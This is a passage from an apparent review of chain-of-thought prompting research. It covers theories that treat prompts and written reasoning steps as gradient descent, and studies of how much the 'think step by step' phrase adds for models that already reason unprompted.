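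These instructions contain no solved examples, yet some fixed changes of weights reproduced most of their effect. This makes it more plausible that a phrase without examples could act like a learned change. However, the researchers still need examples to make a patch, in the form of task inputs paired with the model's own answers, and they do the least-squares calculation outside the forward pass. The loss measures how far the patched model is from the prompted one, so a patch that faithfully copied the effect of a bad instruction would score just as well.

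The second change, to the bias, is the closest link to the step-by-step phrase. Mazzawi and colleagues show that the best fixed vector is the average of d over the examples. They see this as a justification for steering vectors, which researchers had been making without a theory of why averaging should work. Zhang and Viteri's vector for step-by-step reasoning was such an average, though its baseline was a request for an immediate answer rather than no request. On this view, their vector was roughly a fixed patch for the phrase.

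### Rewriting the changes as gradient steps

So far, the theorem says only that a prompt is equivalent to some change of weights. To connect this with learning, Dherin and colleagues let the context grow by one token at a time while the model processes the same final token. Each added token shifts the attention output slightly, so the equivalent weights shift too. If Aᵢ is the attention output after i tokens of context, W₀ is the original matrix and Wᵢ is the matrix equivalent to those i tokens, then

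Wᵢ₊₁ = Wᵢ − h × (gradient of Lᵢ)

with a learning rate of h = 1/|a|². The loss Lᵢ(W) multiplies each entry of W by the corresponding entry of another matrix, Dᵢ, and adds up the products, where

Dᵢ = W₀(Aᵢ − Aᵢ₊₁)aᵀ

In the earlier example, suppose the phrase has only two tokens. The attention output goes from (1, 0) to (1, 0.2) after the first token and to (1, 0.5) after the second. The lower-left entry of the matrix, v, therefore goes from 0 to 0.2 to 0.5. The learning rate is 1, and the loss for the first step is −0.2v. Its gradient is −0.2, so gradient descent raises v by 0.2. The loss for the second step is −0.3v, so gradient descent raises v by another 0.3.

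The equation has the form of gradient descent, but its losses differ from the squared error in the regression experiments. In those experiments, the pairs in the prompt determined the loss before any update, and the loss had a minimum at the best weight. The equation instead has a new loss at every step, with numbers that come from the step itself. None of these losses has a minimum, since −0.2v keeps falling as v rises.

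Changes in a bank balance can be written in the same form. If a balance b goes from 100 to 120 and then to 90, the first change is a gradient step on the loss −20b and the second is a gradient step on the loss 30b, both with a learning rate of 1. These losses give the amounts of the deposit and the withdrawal, but not the reasons for them.

Dherin and colleagues acknowledge that any sequence of additive changes can be written as gradient steps, and that their theorem holds for any prompt and even for untrained weights. Blaine had raised nearly the same objection to Dai and colleagues' algebra.

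Goldwaser and colleagues make the stronger claim that the updates are "not merely algebraic rearrangements" because they amount to gradient descent on a loss of this kind. But their losses include values that the model computes only when given the full prompt, so nobody could write down the losses without first knowing the prompt's effect. They also caution that the equivalence doesn't imply that a transformer runs this learning algorithm.

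### Why "Abrakadabra!" has an update too

In Kojima and colleagues' tests, "Let's think step by step" made answers much more accurate and "Abrakadabra!" did not. Yet each phrase has a weight update that reproduces its effect exactly, and the same formula breaks both updates into gradient steps. If the first phrase changes the vector (1, 0) into (1, 0.5) and the second changes it into (1, −0.3), the formula gives a matrix for each but does not show which phrase works better. Whether (1, 0.5) leads to a worked solution depends on how the rest of the network processes it, which is determined by training.

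The theorem refutes a literal reading of the no-data version. A phrase without examples can change the implicit weights, and there is always some loss for which the changes are gradient steps. But this sense of "optimisation" covers every prompt, whether it improves the answers, worsens them or has no effect, so it can't explain why one phrase works better than another.

An explanation would need a loss that researchers could define before seeing the updates and that measured something about the task. For the juggler problem, the loss might be low when the model gives a high probability to a correct solution. Researchers could then calculate the implicit weights after "Let's", after "Let's think" and so on, and measure the loss each time. It should fall for helpful phrases and stay about the same for "Abrakadabra!".

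Even that would not be enough, because a falling loss would mostly just confirm that the phrase helps. Stronger evidence would be that the updates point close to the direction that reduces the loss fastest, and closer than they do in a model with random weights. The theory would also need a plausible source for the error signal. Without examples, the signal could come only from the wording of the prompt combined with what the model learned in pretraining.

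### Evidence of a task-related loss

Dherin and colleagues argue that the updates in their regression experiments are more than an algebraic coincidence. They gave a trained one-layer transformer prompts made of x and y pairs, and calculated the implicit update after each additional pair. They then fine-tuned the perceptron's weight matrix on the same pairs, one at a time, with a learning rate chosen to suit the problem. Both procedures reduced the error on test queries similarly, and the two sets of weight changes pointed in very similar directions.

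The error is a task-related loss, since its definition doesn't depend on the updates. But its fall is weak evidence that the network learns by optimisation. The researchers had trained the network to predict better as it received more pairs, and the implicit updates reproduce its predictions exactly, so the updates would reduce the error whatever method the network used.

The similar directions are more informative, although two changes might be similar simply because they improve the same predictions. An untrained network would be a useful baseline, as it was when Deutch and colleagues tested Dai and colleagues' claim. The regression prompts also consisted of solved examples, so the result supports the optimisation account where it was already most plausible and doesn't extend to a phrase that comes with no examples.

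In another experiment, Dherin and colleagues replaced the attention layer with a recurrent network, an older design that reads a text one token at a time and keeps a running summary. The theorem also holds for this design. With attention, the changes to the implicit weights shrank towards zero as more pairs were added, but with the recurrent network they remained large and erratic. They suggest that this is why recurrent networks are worse at learning from prompts, and conclude that not all implicit updates are equally useful.

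That conclusion supports the need for something beyond the theorem, since the same algebra describes good and poor learners. But updates can shrink without any learning. Softmax attention computes a weighted average, and adding one item to an average of 100 usually changes it very little, so even the hundredth "Abrakadabra!" in a row would barely change the implicit weights.

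## Treating written steps as steps of gradient descent: 2025 to 2026

The optimisation account describes one forward pass, whereas step-by-step prompting helps over many, and the one-pass version of the argument depends on this mismatch. A defender of the account can reply that the optimisation may also run over many passes. If each pass carries out one step of gradient descent and writes down the result, the next pass can read it and take another step, so the number of layers no longer limits the number of steps.

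For example, suppose a prompt contains a single pair, x = 1 and y = 3, and the model has to find the weight w in y = wx. The right answer is 3. The loss is half of the squared distance from it, ½(w − 3)², so the gradient is w − 3. Starting from 0 with a learning rate of 0.5, gradient descent covers half of the remaining distance at each step:

0 → 1.5 → 2.25 → 2.625

A model that answers after one step has an error of 1.5, half the original. After three steps, the error is 0.375, an eighth of the original, even though the third step applies the same rule as the first.

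### Learning to write successive estimates

Huang, Wang and Lee (2025), in *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought*, proved that a transformer can learn to perform multiple steps of gradient descent by writing intermediate steps. They used regression prompts with n example pairs and d hidden weights, but the network had to output the weights instead of the y for a new x. The pairs are followed by a token that holds the initial estimate of the weights, which is zero. The network, a single layer of linear attention, can give its final estimate immediately or first write k intermediate estimates, each of which is added to the prompt as a new token.

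Without intermediate estimates, such a layer can do no better than one step of gradient descent with a learning rate of n/(n + d + 1), where n is the number of pairs and d is the number of hidden weights. With 20 pairs and 10 weights, the rate is 20/31 (about 0.65), and the step leaves on average 11/31 (about 35%) of the squared error. A larger step would do worse on average, because a small random sample of inputs makes the loss steeper in some directions than in others. With far more pairs than weights, the loss becomes almost equally steep in every direction, the best rate approaches 1, and one step removes nearly all the error.

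With intermediate estimates, the same kind of layer can repeatedly turn an estimate w into

w_new = w − (η/n) × [(w · x₁ − y₁)x₁ + … + (w · xₙ − yₙ)xₙ]

which is exactly one gradient step. Each example's attention score is its error under the current estimate, w · x − y, and its value is a multiple of x. In the one-weight example, the score is 0 − 3 = −3 on the first pass, so the layer adds 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. On the second pass the score is 1.5 − 3 = −1.5, and the layer adds 0.75. With enough examples in the prompt, the number of steps it takes to recover the weights almost exactly grows only with the logarithm of d.

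Huang and colleagues also proved that training can find these weights if it starts from a suitable point. Their training data contained the correct estimate after every gradient step, and the network learned to predict each estimate from the prompt so far. But on a new prompt the network reads its own estimates, so small mistakes could build up. Huang and colleagues proved that the total error stays small even if the network writes more estimates than it saw in training, or if the new inputs vary moderately more in some directions than in others.

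The experiments used 10 hidden weights, 20 pairs and a learning rate of 0.4, and training started from random weights. With 10 intermediate estimates, the loss came close to zero, far below the best possible loss for a single pass, and it kept falling as the number of estimates rose to 40. The trained network's own weights are better evidence of gradient descent than the low loss, because almost all of them were close to zero except those that the theoretical construction uses, which had the predicted pattern.

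For this network, a theory of one pass explains what a series of passes achieves, so the one-pass version of the argument fails here. But the network wrote gradient-descent steps because Huang and colleagues had trained it on them, and ordinary text rarely contains anything like them.

Cai and Cao (2026), in *Transformers with CoT Discover Heavy-Ball Acceleration Through Training*, showed that a network can learn a faster method than the one it was taught. They first trained a similar network on gradient-descent steps, then let it write its own estimates and trained it to bring each one as close as possible to the true weights. It learned to approximate the Heavy-Ball method, which adds part of the previous move to each new one. In the one-weight example, plain gradient descent goes from 1.5 to 2.25. If Heavy-Ball adds a fifth of the previous move of 1.5, it reaches 2.55.

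Nobody had shown the network this method, which needs the two most recent estimates and so makes more use of the written steps than gradient descent does. However, the first stage of training had taught it gradient descent, and the proof assumes specially chosen starting weights. Cai and Cao caution that their analysis doesn't directly apply to how developers train language models.

### When more steps help and when they do harm

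In June 2026, Takanami and Pehlevan worked out what happens as the number of steps grows, in *An Asymptotic Theory of Chain-of-Thought in In-Context Learning*. They trained a layer to output the true weights in a single pass, without showing it intermediate estimates from gradient descent. At test time, they applied it repeatedly to its own output. To make the mathematics tractable, they fixed most of the layer so that each pass takes a gradient step, with one learned matrix in place of the learning rate. The theory therefore assumes gradient descent and describes how well the layer has learned to scale its steps.

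Each step multiplies the remaining error by the same matrix. With one weight, the matrix is a single number, 1 minus the learned rate, and the error shrinks if that number is between −1 and 1. With many weights, the error may shrink in most directions and grow in a few. Suppose the error in one direction starts at 3 and halves at each step, while the error in another starts at 0.3 and grows by 10% per step. The total squared error falls from 9.09 to 0.23 after four steps, then starts to rise and passes 0.6 after ten. This is a simple case of what researchers call overthinking, where further reasoning makes an answer worse.

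The outcome depends on the number of examples in the prompt and on the diversity of the training problems, meaning how many different regression problems the layer saw. Takanami and Pehlevan measured both relative to the number of hidden weights:

| Training problems | Examples in the prompt | Effect of more steps |
|---|---|---|
| Above a threshold | More than one per weight | The error falls exponentially towards zero |
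| Exactly at the threshold | More than one per weight | The error falls towards zero, but much more slowly |
| Above the threshold | Fewer than one per weight | The error falls, then levels off above zero |
| Below the threshold | Any number | The error eventually grows, often after falling at first |

If the training outputs contain no noise, the formula gives a threshold of 3.5 training problems per weight for prompts with two examples per weight, and about 1.6 for prompts with four. Just below the threshold, the best number of steps is large, and it shrinks as the training problems become less diverse. Above the threshold, the information in the prompt limits accuracy. With unlimited training problems and half as many examples as weights, half of the original squared error remains however many steps the layer takes.

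The researchers then trained every part of two attention layers, one linear and one softmax, on problems with 50 weights, and ran each for 20 steps. The same broad patterns appeared, although the softmax layer improved more gradually. So the theory's predictions don't depend entirely on the parts of the layer that the researchers had previously fixed.

In November, the same two researchers returned to training on gradient-descent steps in *How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?* (Takanami and Pehlevan, 2026). They asked what a layer does when it has to run for more steps than its training examples did. In the one-weight example, the correct rule adds 1.5 at each step and subtracts half of the current estimate. The first step starts from zero, so there is nothing to subtract, and a layer trained only on first steps can't learn that part of the rule. It would keep adding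 1.5, writing 1.5, 3, 4.5 and 6, so it would reach the right answer, 3, at the second step and then overshoot it.

In this case the error grows by a fixed amount per step, so the squared error grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. If a layer has learned to subtract the wrong amount, it may multiply its errors, making the squared error grow exponentially. With enough training steps after the first, the layer recovers gradient descent exactly and can continue it indefinitely. Prompts with fewer examples than weights need more training steps, and for these prompts, adding steps can make long runs worse before it makes them better.

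These are specific predictions about when written steps should fail, and they follow from how gradient descent works. However, the steps they describe are lists of numbers, each an estimate of the final answer, while a language model writes sentences, most of which are not estimates of its answer.

### Pseudo-gradient updates in QwQ-32B

In May 2025, Liu, Liu and colleagues extended the idea to language models in *Deciphering Trajectory-Aided LLM Reasoning*. They treat each token of a model's reasoning as a "pseudo-gradient update", meaning that reading the token acts like a change to the model's weights that follows the gradient of the loss for the question.

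Their proof shows only that, for the first token of the reasoning, some set of changed weights would give roughly the same output without the token. The match is approximate because the proof may have to replace the new token with the closest combination of tokens already in the prompt. The exact weight-change formulas published two months later avoid this step. The proof does not connect the changed weights to the gradient of any loss.

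The main evidence comes from tests of QwQ-32B, a model trained to reason at length, on four problems from AIME24, the 2024 edition of a demanding American school mathematics competition. One problem asks how long a 9-kilometre walk with a coffee stop takes at a certain speed, and the answer is 204 minutes. Liu and colleagues cut off the model's reasoning at many points, added the correct answer, and recorded the probability the model assigned to it. Their loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, about 4.6 when the probability is 1% and 0.1 when it is 90%. The loss fell over the course of the reasoning on all four problems. Qwen3-32B, a related model, showed a similar pattern.

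When the reasoning led to a wrong answer, the loss showed no downward trend. Liu and colleagues see this as a sign of a strong connection between reasoning and optimisation. But reasoning that leads to a wrong answer is unlikely to make a model more confident in the right one, whatever the mechanism. The result also fits poorly with their definition, which treats every token as a gradient step on the loss for the correct answer. A model solving a new problem doesn't have the correct answer, so it can't calculate this loss or its gradient.

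They also drew the reasoning as a path through a landscape of losses, but this adds no evidence of descent beyond the simpler graph, which already showed the loss falling. To make the landscape, they changed QwQ's weights in two random directions and measured the loss each time. They did not measure where the reasoning moved the model in that landscape. One coordinate of the path is time, and they chose the other by finding the nearest contour with the same loss, so the path goes downhill because the loss fell.

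Other findings are consistent with the account but do not support it over other explanations. Words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively" came with unusually large changes in the loss, and Liu and colleagues suggest that these words help the model escape saddle points, flat places where gradient descent can stall. But the words also often introduce a new approach to the problem, which would affect the model's confidence whether or not its written steps act as gradient descent.

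If each token is an update, longer reasoning should work better. Liu and colleagues tested this by training a 7-billion-parameter model on longer solutions from one model or shorter solutions from another, then counting the problems it solved at least once in eight attempts. It solved 37% of AIME24 with the longer solutions and 20% with the shorter ones, but on another set of hard problems it did slightly worse with the longer solutions (25% compared with 27%). The two sources may have differed in quality, so the comparison doesn't isolate length. In another experiment, Qwen3-32B did about as well with short summaries of its reasoning as with the full text, at least when it had 16 attempts. Liu and colleagues interpret the summaries as more efficient optimisation paths, so their account can fit the results whether or not longer reasoning works better.

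### A reward for rising confidence

In December, the same group introduced RePro, a training method based on this view, in *Rectifying LLM Thought from Lens of Optimization* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Reinforcement learning usually rewards a model for a correct final answer. RePro adds a reward for reasoning that behaves like good optimisation, measuring progress by the model's confidence in the correct answer.

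The first part of the extra reward measures how much confidence has risen since before the reasoning began, and the second measures how steadily it rose. The steadiness score is the share of all pairs of points in the reasoning where confidence is higher at the later point. If confidence goes from 0.1 to 0.3 to 0.2 to 0.6, this is true of five of the six pairs, so the score is about 0.83. To save computation, RePro scores only the ten passages in each solution that the model was most uncertain how to begin.

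The table compares RePro with GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, on two years of the AIME competition. Each score is the average percentage correct over 16 runs of 30 problems.

| Model | AIME24, GRPO | AIME24, with RePro | AIME25, GRPO | AIME25, with RePro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 32.9 | 36.0 | 25.3 | 26.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 47.3 | 49.8 | 34.8 | 37.9 |
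| Qwen3-8B | 75.6 | 76.1 | 67.9 | 68.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 23.5 | 21.0 | 19.1 | 16.7 |

The gains for the two smallest models are modest but useful. The gain for the 8-billion-parameter model on AIME24 is two or three more correct answers out of 480. RePro lowered both scores for the last model, the only one in the table without earlier training in long reasoning. With RePro, the DeepSeek model also used fewer tokens on every benchmark and abandoned its approach less often.

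RePro seems worthwhile as a training method for small reasoning models, but it is weak evidence that reasoning is gradient descent. Liu and colleagues call the actual optimisation process complex and measure confidence as a stand-in, so they never compare a reasoning step with a gradient. Rewarding passages that make the right answer more likely would be sensible on any theory of reasoning. They also found that models did slightly better when the reward gave less weight to steadiness, although steadiness is the part based most closely on the comparison with optimisation.

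*Efficient Reasoning via Constrained Optimization in Latent Space* (2026) defines the progress of a reasoning step in much the same way, as the change in the model's expected accuracy after that step. This definition needs no gradient, so a step that raises expected accuracy is not necessarily a gradient step. *∇-Reasoner* (2026), by contrast, calculates the gradient of a specified loss while the model is answering and uses it to revise the response.

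### Prompts without examples

None of the regression proofs covers a question followed only by "Let's think step by step". In Huang and colleagues' construction, as in the one-pass version, the attention sum has no terms without examples, so the estimate stays at 0 however many steps the model writes. In Takanami and Pehlevan's June theory, the share of the error that remains likewise approaches 100% as the number of examples approaches zero.

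However, a question can contain its own error signal. In Kojima and colleagues' candy problem, Megan has 16 pieces and eats 8 a day, so the right number of days satisfies 8 × days = 16. A guess of 3 days misses this by 8 pieces. A model could start with a guess and correct it until the equation holds, without any solved example. But the model in that experiment calculated the answer directly, with 16 as an intermediate quantity rather than a first estimate.

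The pseudo-gradient account applies to prompts without examples, since the AIME tests contained none. But like Dai and colleagues' theory, it treats the instruction as part of the starting point, so it addresses only what written steps do, not why a phrase leads the model to write them. Even then, it has to predict more than rising confidence in the right answer, because a correct long division also makes the right answer more probable as it goes on.

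Changing a step partway through could help tell the two apart. Gradient descent corrects itself as long as the examples stay in the prompt. If someone replaces the estimate 2.25 with 1, the next two estimates are 2 and 2.5, and the sequence still approaches 3. But a mistake in a calculation carries forward, as in the boxing problem, where a wrong number of punches per round gives a wrong total. A model might also notice the mistake by checking its work, so the stronger prediction of gradient descent is that each later step removes a fixed share of the remaining error.

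Researchers could also check, as with phrases, how closely a written step's effect inside the model matches a real gradient step. The match should be closer than for other text that raises confidence by the same amount, such as a hint. Liu and colleagues report neither test in either paper.

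## Measuring the gain in models that reason unprompted: 2024 to 2026

Researchers measure what "Let's think step by step" adds by comparing a model's answers with and without the phrase in the prompt. In 2022, the answers without it rarely contained reasoning. Many later models write out steps even when the prompt doesn't ask for them, so both sets of answers may now contain reasoning.

Models began to reason unprompted because of their training. Wang and Zhou found that pretrained models could already write useful solutions but rarely started one. Instruction tuning on worked solutions makes a model more likely to start one, and reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers makes this more likely still wherever steps help. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) noted that ChatGPT and Llama 3.1 already reasoned in writing by default when given a reasoning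 problem.

In September 2024, OpenAI introduced o1, a model trained to reason at length before replying, but hid the reasoning from users. In *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the software developer Simon Willison objected that he could no longer see how the model evaluated a complex prompt. OpenAI still hides this text but reports how many "reasoning tokens" each reply used, so testers can measure how much a model reasoned without seeing what it wrote.

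In the formula for the phrase's gain, (p_after − p_before) × (a_s − a_d), such training raises p_before, the share of answers with steps when the prompt lacks the phrase. Suppose a model already writes steps in 98% of its answers without the phrase, and is right 90% of the time with steps and 40% without them. Adding the phrase can then raise accuracy by at most 0.02 × 50, or one percentage point, even though writing steps raises it by 50 points. A small gain from the phrase therefore doesn't mean that written steps have stopped helping.

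### Gains in mathematics and logic

Sprague and colleagues searched 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and found 110 that compared chain-of-thought prompts with direct answers, in 1,218 experiments. Chain of thought raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks (such as sorting words or tracking a coin), 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average score was 56.8 with chain of thought and 56.1 without it.

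Their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets showed the same pattern. Gains reached 66.9 points on GSM8K, but tests of everyday knowledge and reading comprehension showed little or no gain. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, up to 95% of the improvement came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's response.

To find out why, the researchers split problems into planning and execution. A model first wrote a plan, which for mathematics was a short Python program. The model then answered immediately or worked through the plan step by step, or the researchers ran the plan with other software. In many cases, the plan alone accounted for less than half of the gain. Working through it helped more, and running it with software usually helped most. Written steps therefore seem to help mainly by keeping track of intermediate results, which fits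 the explanation that writing steps lets a model do more serial computation.

These figures are for models from 2024 and earlier. To get direct answers, Sprague and colleagues told models to answer immediately, and checked that the answer came early in the output on average. This limits how much reasoning those outputs could contain, but doesn't exclude it.

### A shrinking benefit

In June 2025, Meincke and colleagues published a Wharton School report, *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*. According to *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026), its main result was that asking for a chain of thought helped models without special training in reasoning, especially older or smaller ones, but made a negligible difference to dedicated reasoning models. The Wharton researchers ran each question 25 times and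 compared this request with either asking for the answer alone or giving the question with no instruction. Models can still reason under both of these comparison prompts, so the report may show a decline in the value of asking for reasoning rather than in the value of reasoning itself.

Worked examples had also lost much of their value. In the 2022 tests with text-davinci-002, eight of them beat the step-by-step phrase on arithmetic. Cheng, Pan and colleagues repeated the comparison in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025), testing newer open models, including the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 series, on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of harder problems. Stronger models usually did at least as well without examples as with eight.

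Part of the examples' apparent advantage came from the scoring. Common testing software took the last number in a reply as the answer, but models often put their answer in a box and kept writing. Examples taught the models to finish in the expected form, which raised the models' scores. When Cheng and colleagues read the answer from the box instead, the prompt without examples scored highest on GSM8K.

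They also replaced half of the tokens in the examples with "XXX". This made little difference to the largest Qwen2.5 model, with 72 billion parameters, which sometimes did slightly better with the damaged examples. Solutions written by stronger models, including DeepSeek-R1, generally worked better as examples than the traditional ones but rarely beat having no examples. However, worked examples improved the reasoning of several weaker or older models, such as Llama 2 7B. Those models may have lacked solution methods that newer ones learned in training.

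This is evidence that demonstrations teach strong models little about how to solve school mathematics, which they already know well. It doesn't show what they learn from demonstrations of an unfamiliar task. The study also can't measure the effect of the phrase, because every prompt, with or without examples, included the instruction "Please reason step by step".

By 2026, the effect of asking for reasoning still varied widely between models. *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (Pan, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on written descriptions of household scenes. On questions about directions from a changed viewpoint, a request for reasoning raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score from 10.2% to 42.7% but lowered Qwen2.5-7B's by 15.6 points. Qwen3.5-Flash gained 23.8 points on the same questions but lost 19.6 when it had to output a map of the scene as structured data.

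Some of these losses reflected formatting errors more than poor spatial reasoning. The maps had to be in JSON, a data format, and 11 of the 13 models produced valid JSON less often when the prompt asked for reasoning. Mistral-7B's rate of valid JSON fell from 70.4% to 7.3%. Pan and colleagues suggest that the reasoning used up space the models needed for the data. They did not test models trained to reason at length.

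### What developers advise

OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices*, a guide to o1, o3 and o4-mini, advises against telling these models to "think step by step". According to the guide, the instruction is unnecessary because the models already reason internally, and it can sometimes make results worse. OpenAI also recommends trying a prompt without examples first.

Later advice addresses the same habit less directly. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI recommends describing the desired outcome and leaving out step-by-step guidance unless the exact path matters. This advice concerns prescribing particular steps, which "think step by step" doesn't do. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers who use the "pro" mode of GPT-5.6 don't need to ask the model to "think harder". They control the amount of reasoning with a setting in the request. The prompting advice for GPT-6 doesn't mention step-by-step phrases.

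In its 2025 documentation, Anthropic still recommended chain-of-thought prompts for tasks that a person would need to think through, such as complex mathematics, but warned that the longer output could slow the reply. When Claude's built-in thinking was on, Anthropic recommended starting with general instructions and adding more detailed steps only if problems appeared. For short tasks with thinking switched off, it recommended using a traditional chain-of-thought prompt instead.

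Ariel and colleagues report that the current flagship models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reason by default and reject requests to switch reasoning off. Developers can still switch it off in OpenAI's cheaper GPT-6 Luna. To get a direct answer from the flagships, a tester has to ask for one or write the beginning of it.

### Requested and forced answers

Ariel and colleagues tested how much this choice matters. They gave each question to a model in three ways:

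- With chain of thought, the prompt included "Let's think step by step".
- In the requested baseline, the prompt asked for only the final answer, without any working.
- In the forced baseline, the prompt was the same, but the researchers wrote the opening of the answer box into the model's reply and cut the model off after at most 16 more tokens.

One question asks which number to multiply 10 by to divide it by ⅔. With chain of thought, a Qwen model took 218 tokens to reach the correct answer, 3/2. When prompted for only the final answer, it still wrote 84 tokens, beginning with the rule for dividing by a fraction, and again answered 3/2. When forced to give only the answer, it wrongly gave 10 × 3/2.

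The main experiment covered 29 open-weight models with up to 35 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral, Phi and Qwen families. The researchers tested them on GSM8K, BIG-Bench Hard (a mixture of logic and language tasks) and the 398 questions with numerical answers in MATH-500, a competition set. They held out a fourth benchmark, HotpotQA, to check their conclusions. Because small changes in wording can alter a score, they repeated every condition with 24 randomly drawn prompt templates.

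A requested answer counted as long if it exceeded 16 tokens, the limit in the forced condition. On average, models gave long answers to 43% of the questions in GSM8K, 43% in MATH-500 and 32% in BIG-Bench Hard, even though the prompt asked for no working. On GSM8K the share ranged from 0% to 100% across models.

A long answer might only restate the question, so the researchers used another language model to check 2,525 requested answers for reasoning. Its judgements agreed with those of two human readers about as well as the readers agreed with each other. It found a reasoning step in 63% of the long answers on GSM8K and 68% on MATH-500, but in at most 1% of the short ones. Roughly a quarter of all requested answers on GSM8K therefore contained some reasoning.

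That reasoning made the baseline more accurate. On the MATH-500 questions that models answered at length, they were right 38.0% of the time when asked for only the answer, 17.7% when forced to give only the answer, and 46.9% with chain of thought. On the questions they answered briefly, they were right 24.3% of the time when asked and 27.9% when forced. Models also tended to write long answers to harder questions, where reasoning in steps helps more.

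The wording of the request changed the scores considerably. Almost every GSM8K answer was long when the prompt didn't mention working, and a third were still long when it included an instruction not to show any working "under any circumstances". Accuracy in the forced condition stayed between 22.8% and 25.1% with every prompt.

### The same model with two different gains

Qwen4-Max, a commercial model that the researchers ran with its reasoning mode off, was the most accurate of all the models they tested on both mathematics benchmarks. It answered the same 100 questions from each benchmark under every template:

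| Benchmark | Requested accuracy | Forced accuracy | Accuracy with chain of thought | Long requested answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 94.9% | 90.2% | 96.3% | 76% |
| MATH-500 | 95.5% | 83.9% | 98.9% | 76% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 84.0% | 75.9% | 92.0% | 39% |

Ariel and colleagues then ran the model on all 398 MATH-500 questions with eight of the templates. Chain of thought improved on its requested answers by 2.7 points and on its forced answers by 16.0. The smaller figure is a poor measure of how much written steps matter to a strong model, because 79% of the requested answers were long, and all 80 of the long answers the researchers sampled from GSM8K and MATH-500 contained a reasoning step.

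A simple correction connects the two gains. Let C be accuracy with chain of thought, F accuracy in the forced condition, and w the share of long requested answers. If long answers score like chain-of-thought answers and short ones like forced answers, then

requested accuracy = w × C + (1 − w) × F

and the gain over it is

C − requested accuracy = (1 − w) × (C − F)

For Qwen4-Max, the correction gives a gain of (1 − 0.79) × 16.0, or about 3.4 points, close to the measured 2.7. It is a special case of the two-factor formula, in which the phrase raises the share of answers with steps from w to 1.

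The correction also worked fairly well for the 29 open models on mathematics. The researchers compared each pair of models to see which gained more from chain of thought. On MATH-500, changing the baseline reversed the order of 84 of the 406 pairs, while the corrected gain ordered only 24 pairs differently from the requested gain. The correction did not help on HotpotQA, where many answers are long names, so length does not indicate reasoning. Chain of thought also added little there.

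The baseline also affected support for the well-known 2022 claim that larger models gain more. Ariel and colleagues tested the claim in eight series of models of different sizes. On MATH-500, it held in seven series with requested answers but only four with forced ones. On BIG-Bench Hard, it held in six with requested answers and all eight with forced ones. The requested baseline therefore doesn't always hide the effect of size, and researchers need to state their baseline when they make claims about which models benefit.

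The forced baseline is also flawed, because starting a model's reply can evidently change more than the amount of reasoning. One Qwen model rarely reasoned when researchers only asked for the answer, yet it scored 50.7% on MATH-500 when they began its reply and 36.2% when they only asked, even after they counted correct answers in the wrong format. Ariel and colleagues conclude that neither baseline isolates the effect of reasoning.

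In eight open models with a built-in reasoning mode, the phrase could provide much of that mode's benefit. With the mode off, the models averaged 43.1% on GSM8K when forced to give the answer alone, 56.6% when only asked to, and 95.5% with the phrase. With the mode on and no phrase, they averaged 84.6%, partly because some ran out of tokens. Models that rarely ran out came close to the score with the phrase on GSM8K and exceeded it on MATH-500. The phrase and the reasoning mode seem to draw on largely the same ability.

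### The 2022 baseline

The baseline in Kojima and colleagues' main experiment was closer to forcing the model to answer immediately than to asking it to. Their cue, "The answer (arabic numerals) is", began the answer for the model, and they scored only the first number that followed. They did not stop the model after a few words, so it could have written some working first, but the cue made that unlikely.

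The 61-point gain on MultiArith is not comparable with a gain of two or three points over requested answers today. The gain appears to have shrunk partly because stronger models have less room to improve and partly because baselines now contain reasoning. Qwen4-Max's 16-point gain over forced answers is the fairer comparison, although it comes from a different and harder set of problems.

### How solved examples stop a model from reasoning

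Demonstrations can also change how often a model reasons. Ariel and colleagues placed five GSM8K questions before the real one, each with its final answer but no working. The share of requested answers that were long fell from 43.7% to 4.0%, and accuracy fell by an average of 5.67 points. In the forced condition, which left no room for reasoning with or without the examples, adding them raised accuracy by 2.87 points.

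Both results are possible if the examples make direct answers slightly better but reasoning much rarer. Suppose a model is right 26% of the time when it answers directly and 46% when it writes steps, and it writes steps for 44% of questions. Its overall accuracy is 34.8%. If five examples raise direct accuracy to 29% but cut the share of answers with steps to 4%, overall accuracy falls to 29.7%. A test that forced the model to answer directly would show a three-point improvement.

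The models whose long answers fell most tended to be the ones where the effect of the examples changed sign between the baselines. The correlation was moderate (0.44) and uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.06 to 0.75.

On BIG-Bench Hard, the examples mostly helped with answer format. They raised requested accuracy by 21.72 points when answers had to be in the required box, but by only 1.42 points when the researchers also accepted correct answers in other forms.

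This is a problem for both theories, because few-shot scores are a large part of the evidence about in-context learning. A model that does better after five examples may have learned something from them, as the optimisation account proposes, or used them to identify the task. It may also have picked up the answer format, or started or stopped writing steps. Neither the 5.67-point loss nor the 2.87-point gain shows whether the models learned from the examples, because the examples also indicate what sort of answer to give.

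The problem is smaller for experiments that measure only the next token, such as Shen and colleagues' comparison of prompting with fine-tuning, because the model cannot write steps before the measurement. It is serious for any comparison between the step-by-step phrase and a few-shot prompt. Worked examples and the phrase both encourage the model to write steps, though the phrase doesn't show any, while plain examples discourage it. A difference in accuracy between these prompts could therefore come entirely from how often the model reasons.

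### A sound test of the phrase

Ariel and colleagues set out to measure the gain from written reasoning, and their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the phrase "think step by step". Their baseline prompt includes an instruction not to show working, which the chain-of-thought prompt replaces with a new instruction. An ordinary user who leaves out the phrase doesn't forbid working. Nearly all GSM8K answers were already long when the prompt didn't mention working, so the phrase probably can't make written steps much more common in such models.

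A test of the phrase itself would compare the question alone, the question with the phrase, and the question with an irrelevant sentence such as "Abrakadabra!", keeping everything else in the prompt the same. A forced answer to each question would then help to show what the steps are worth. The test would also need several precautions:

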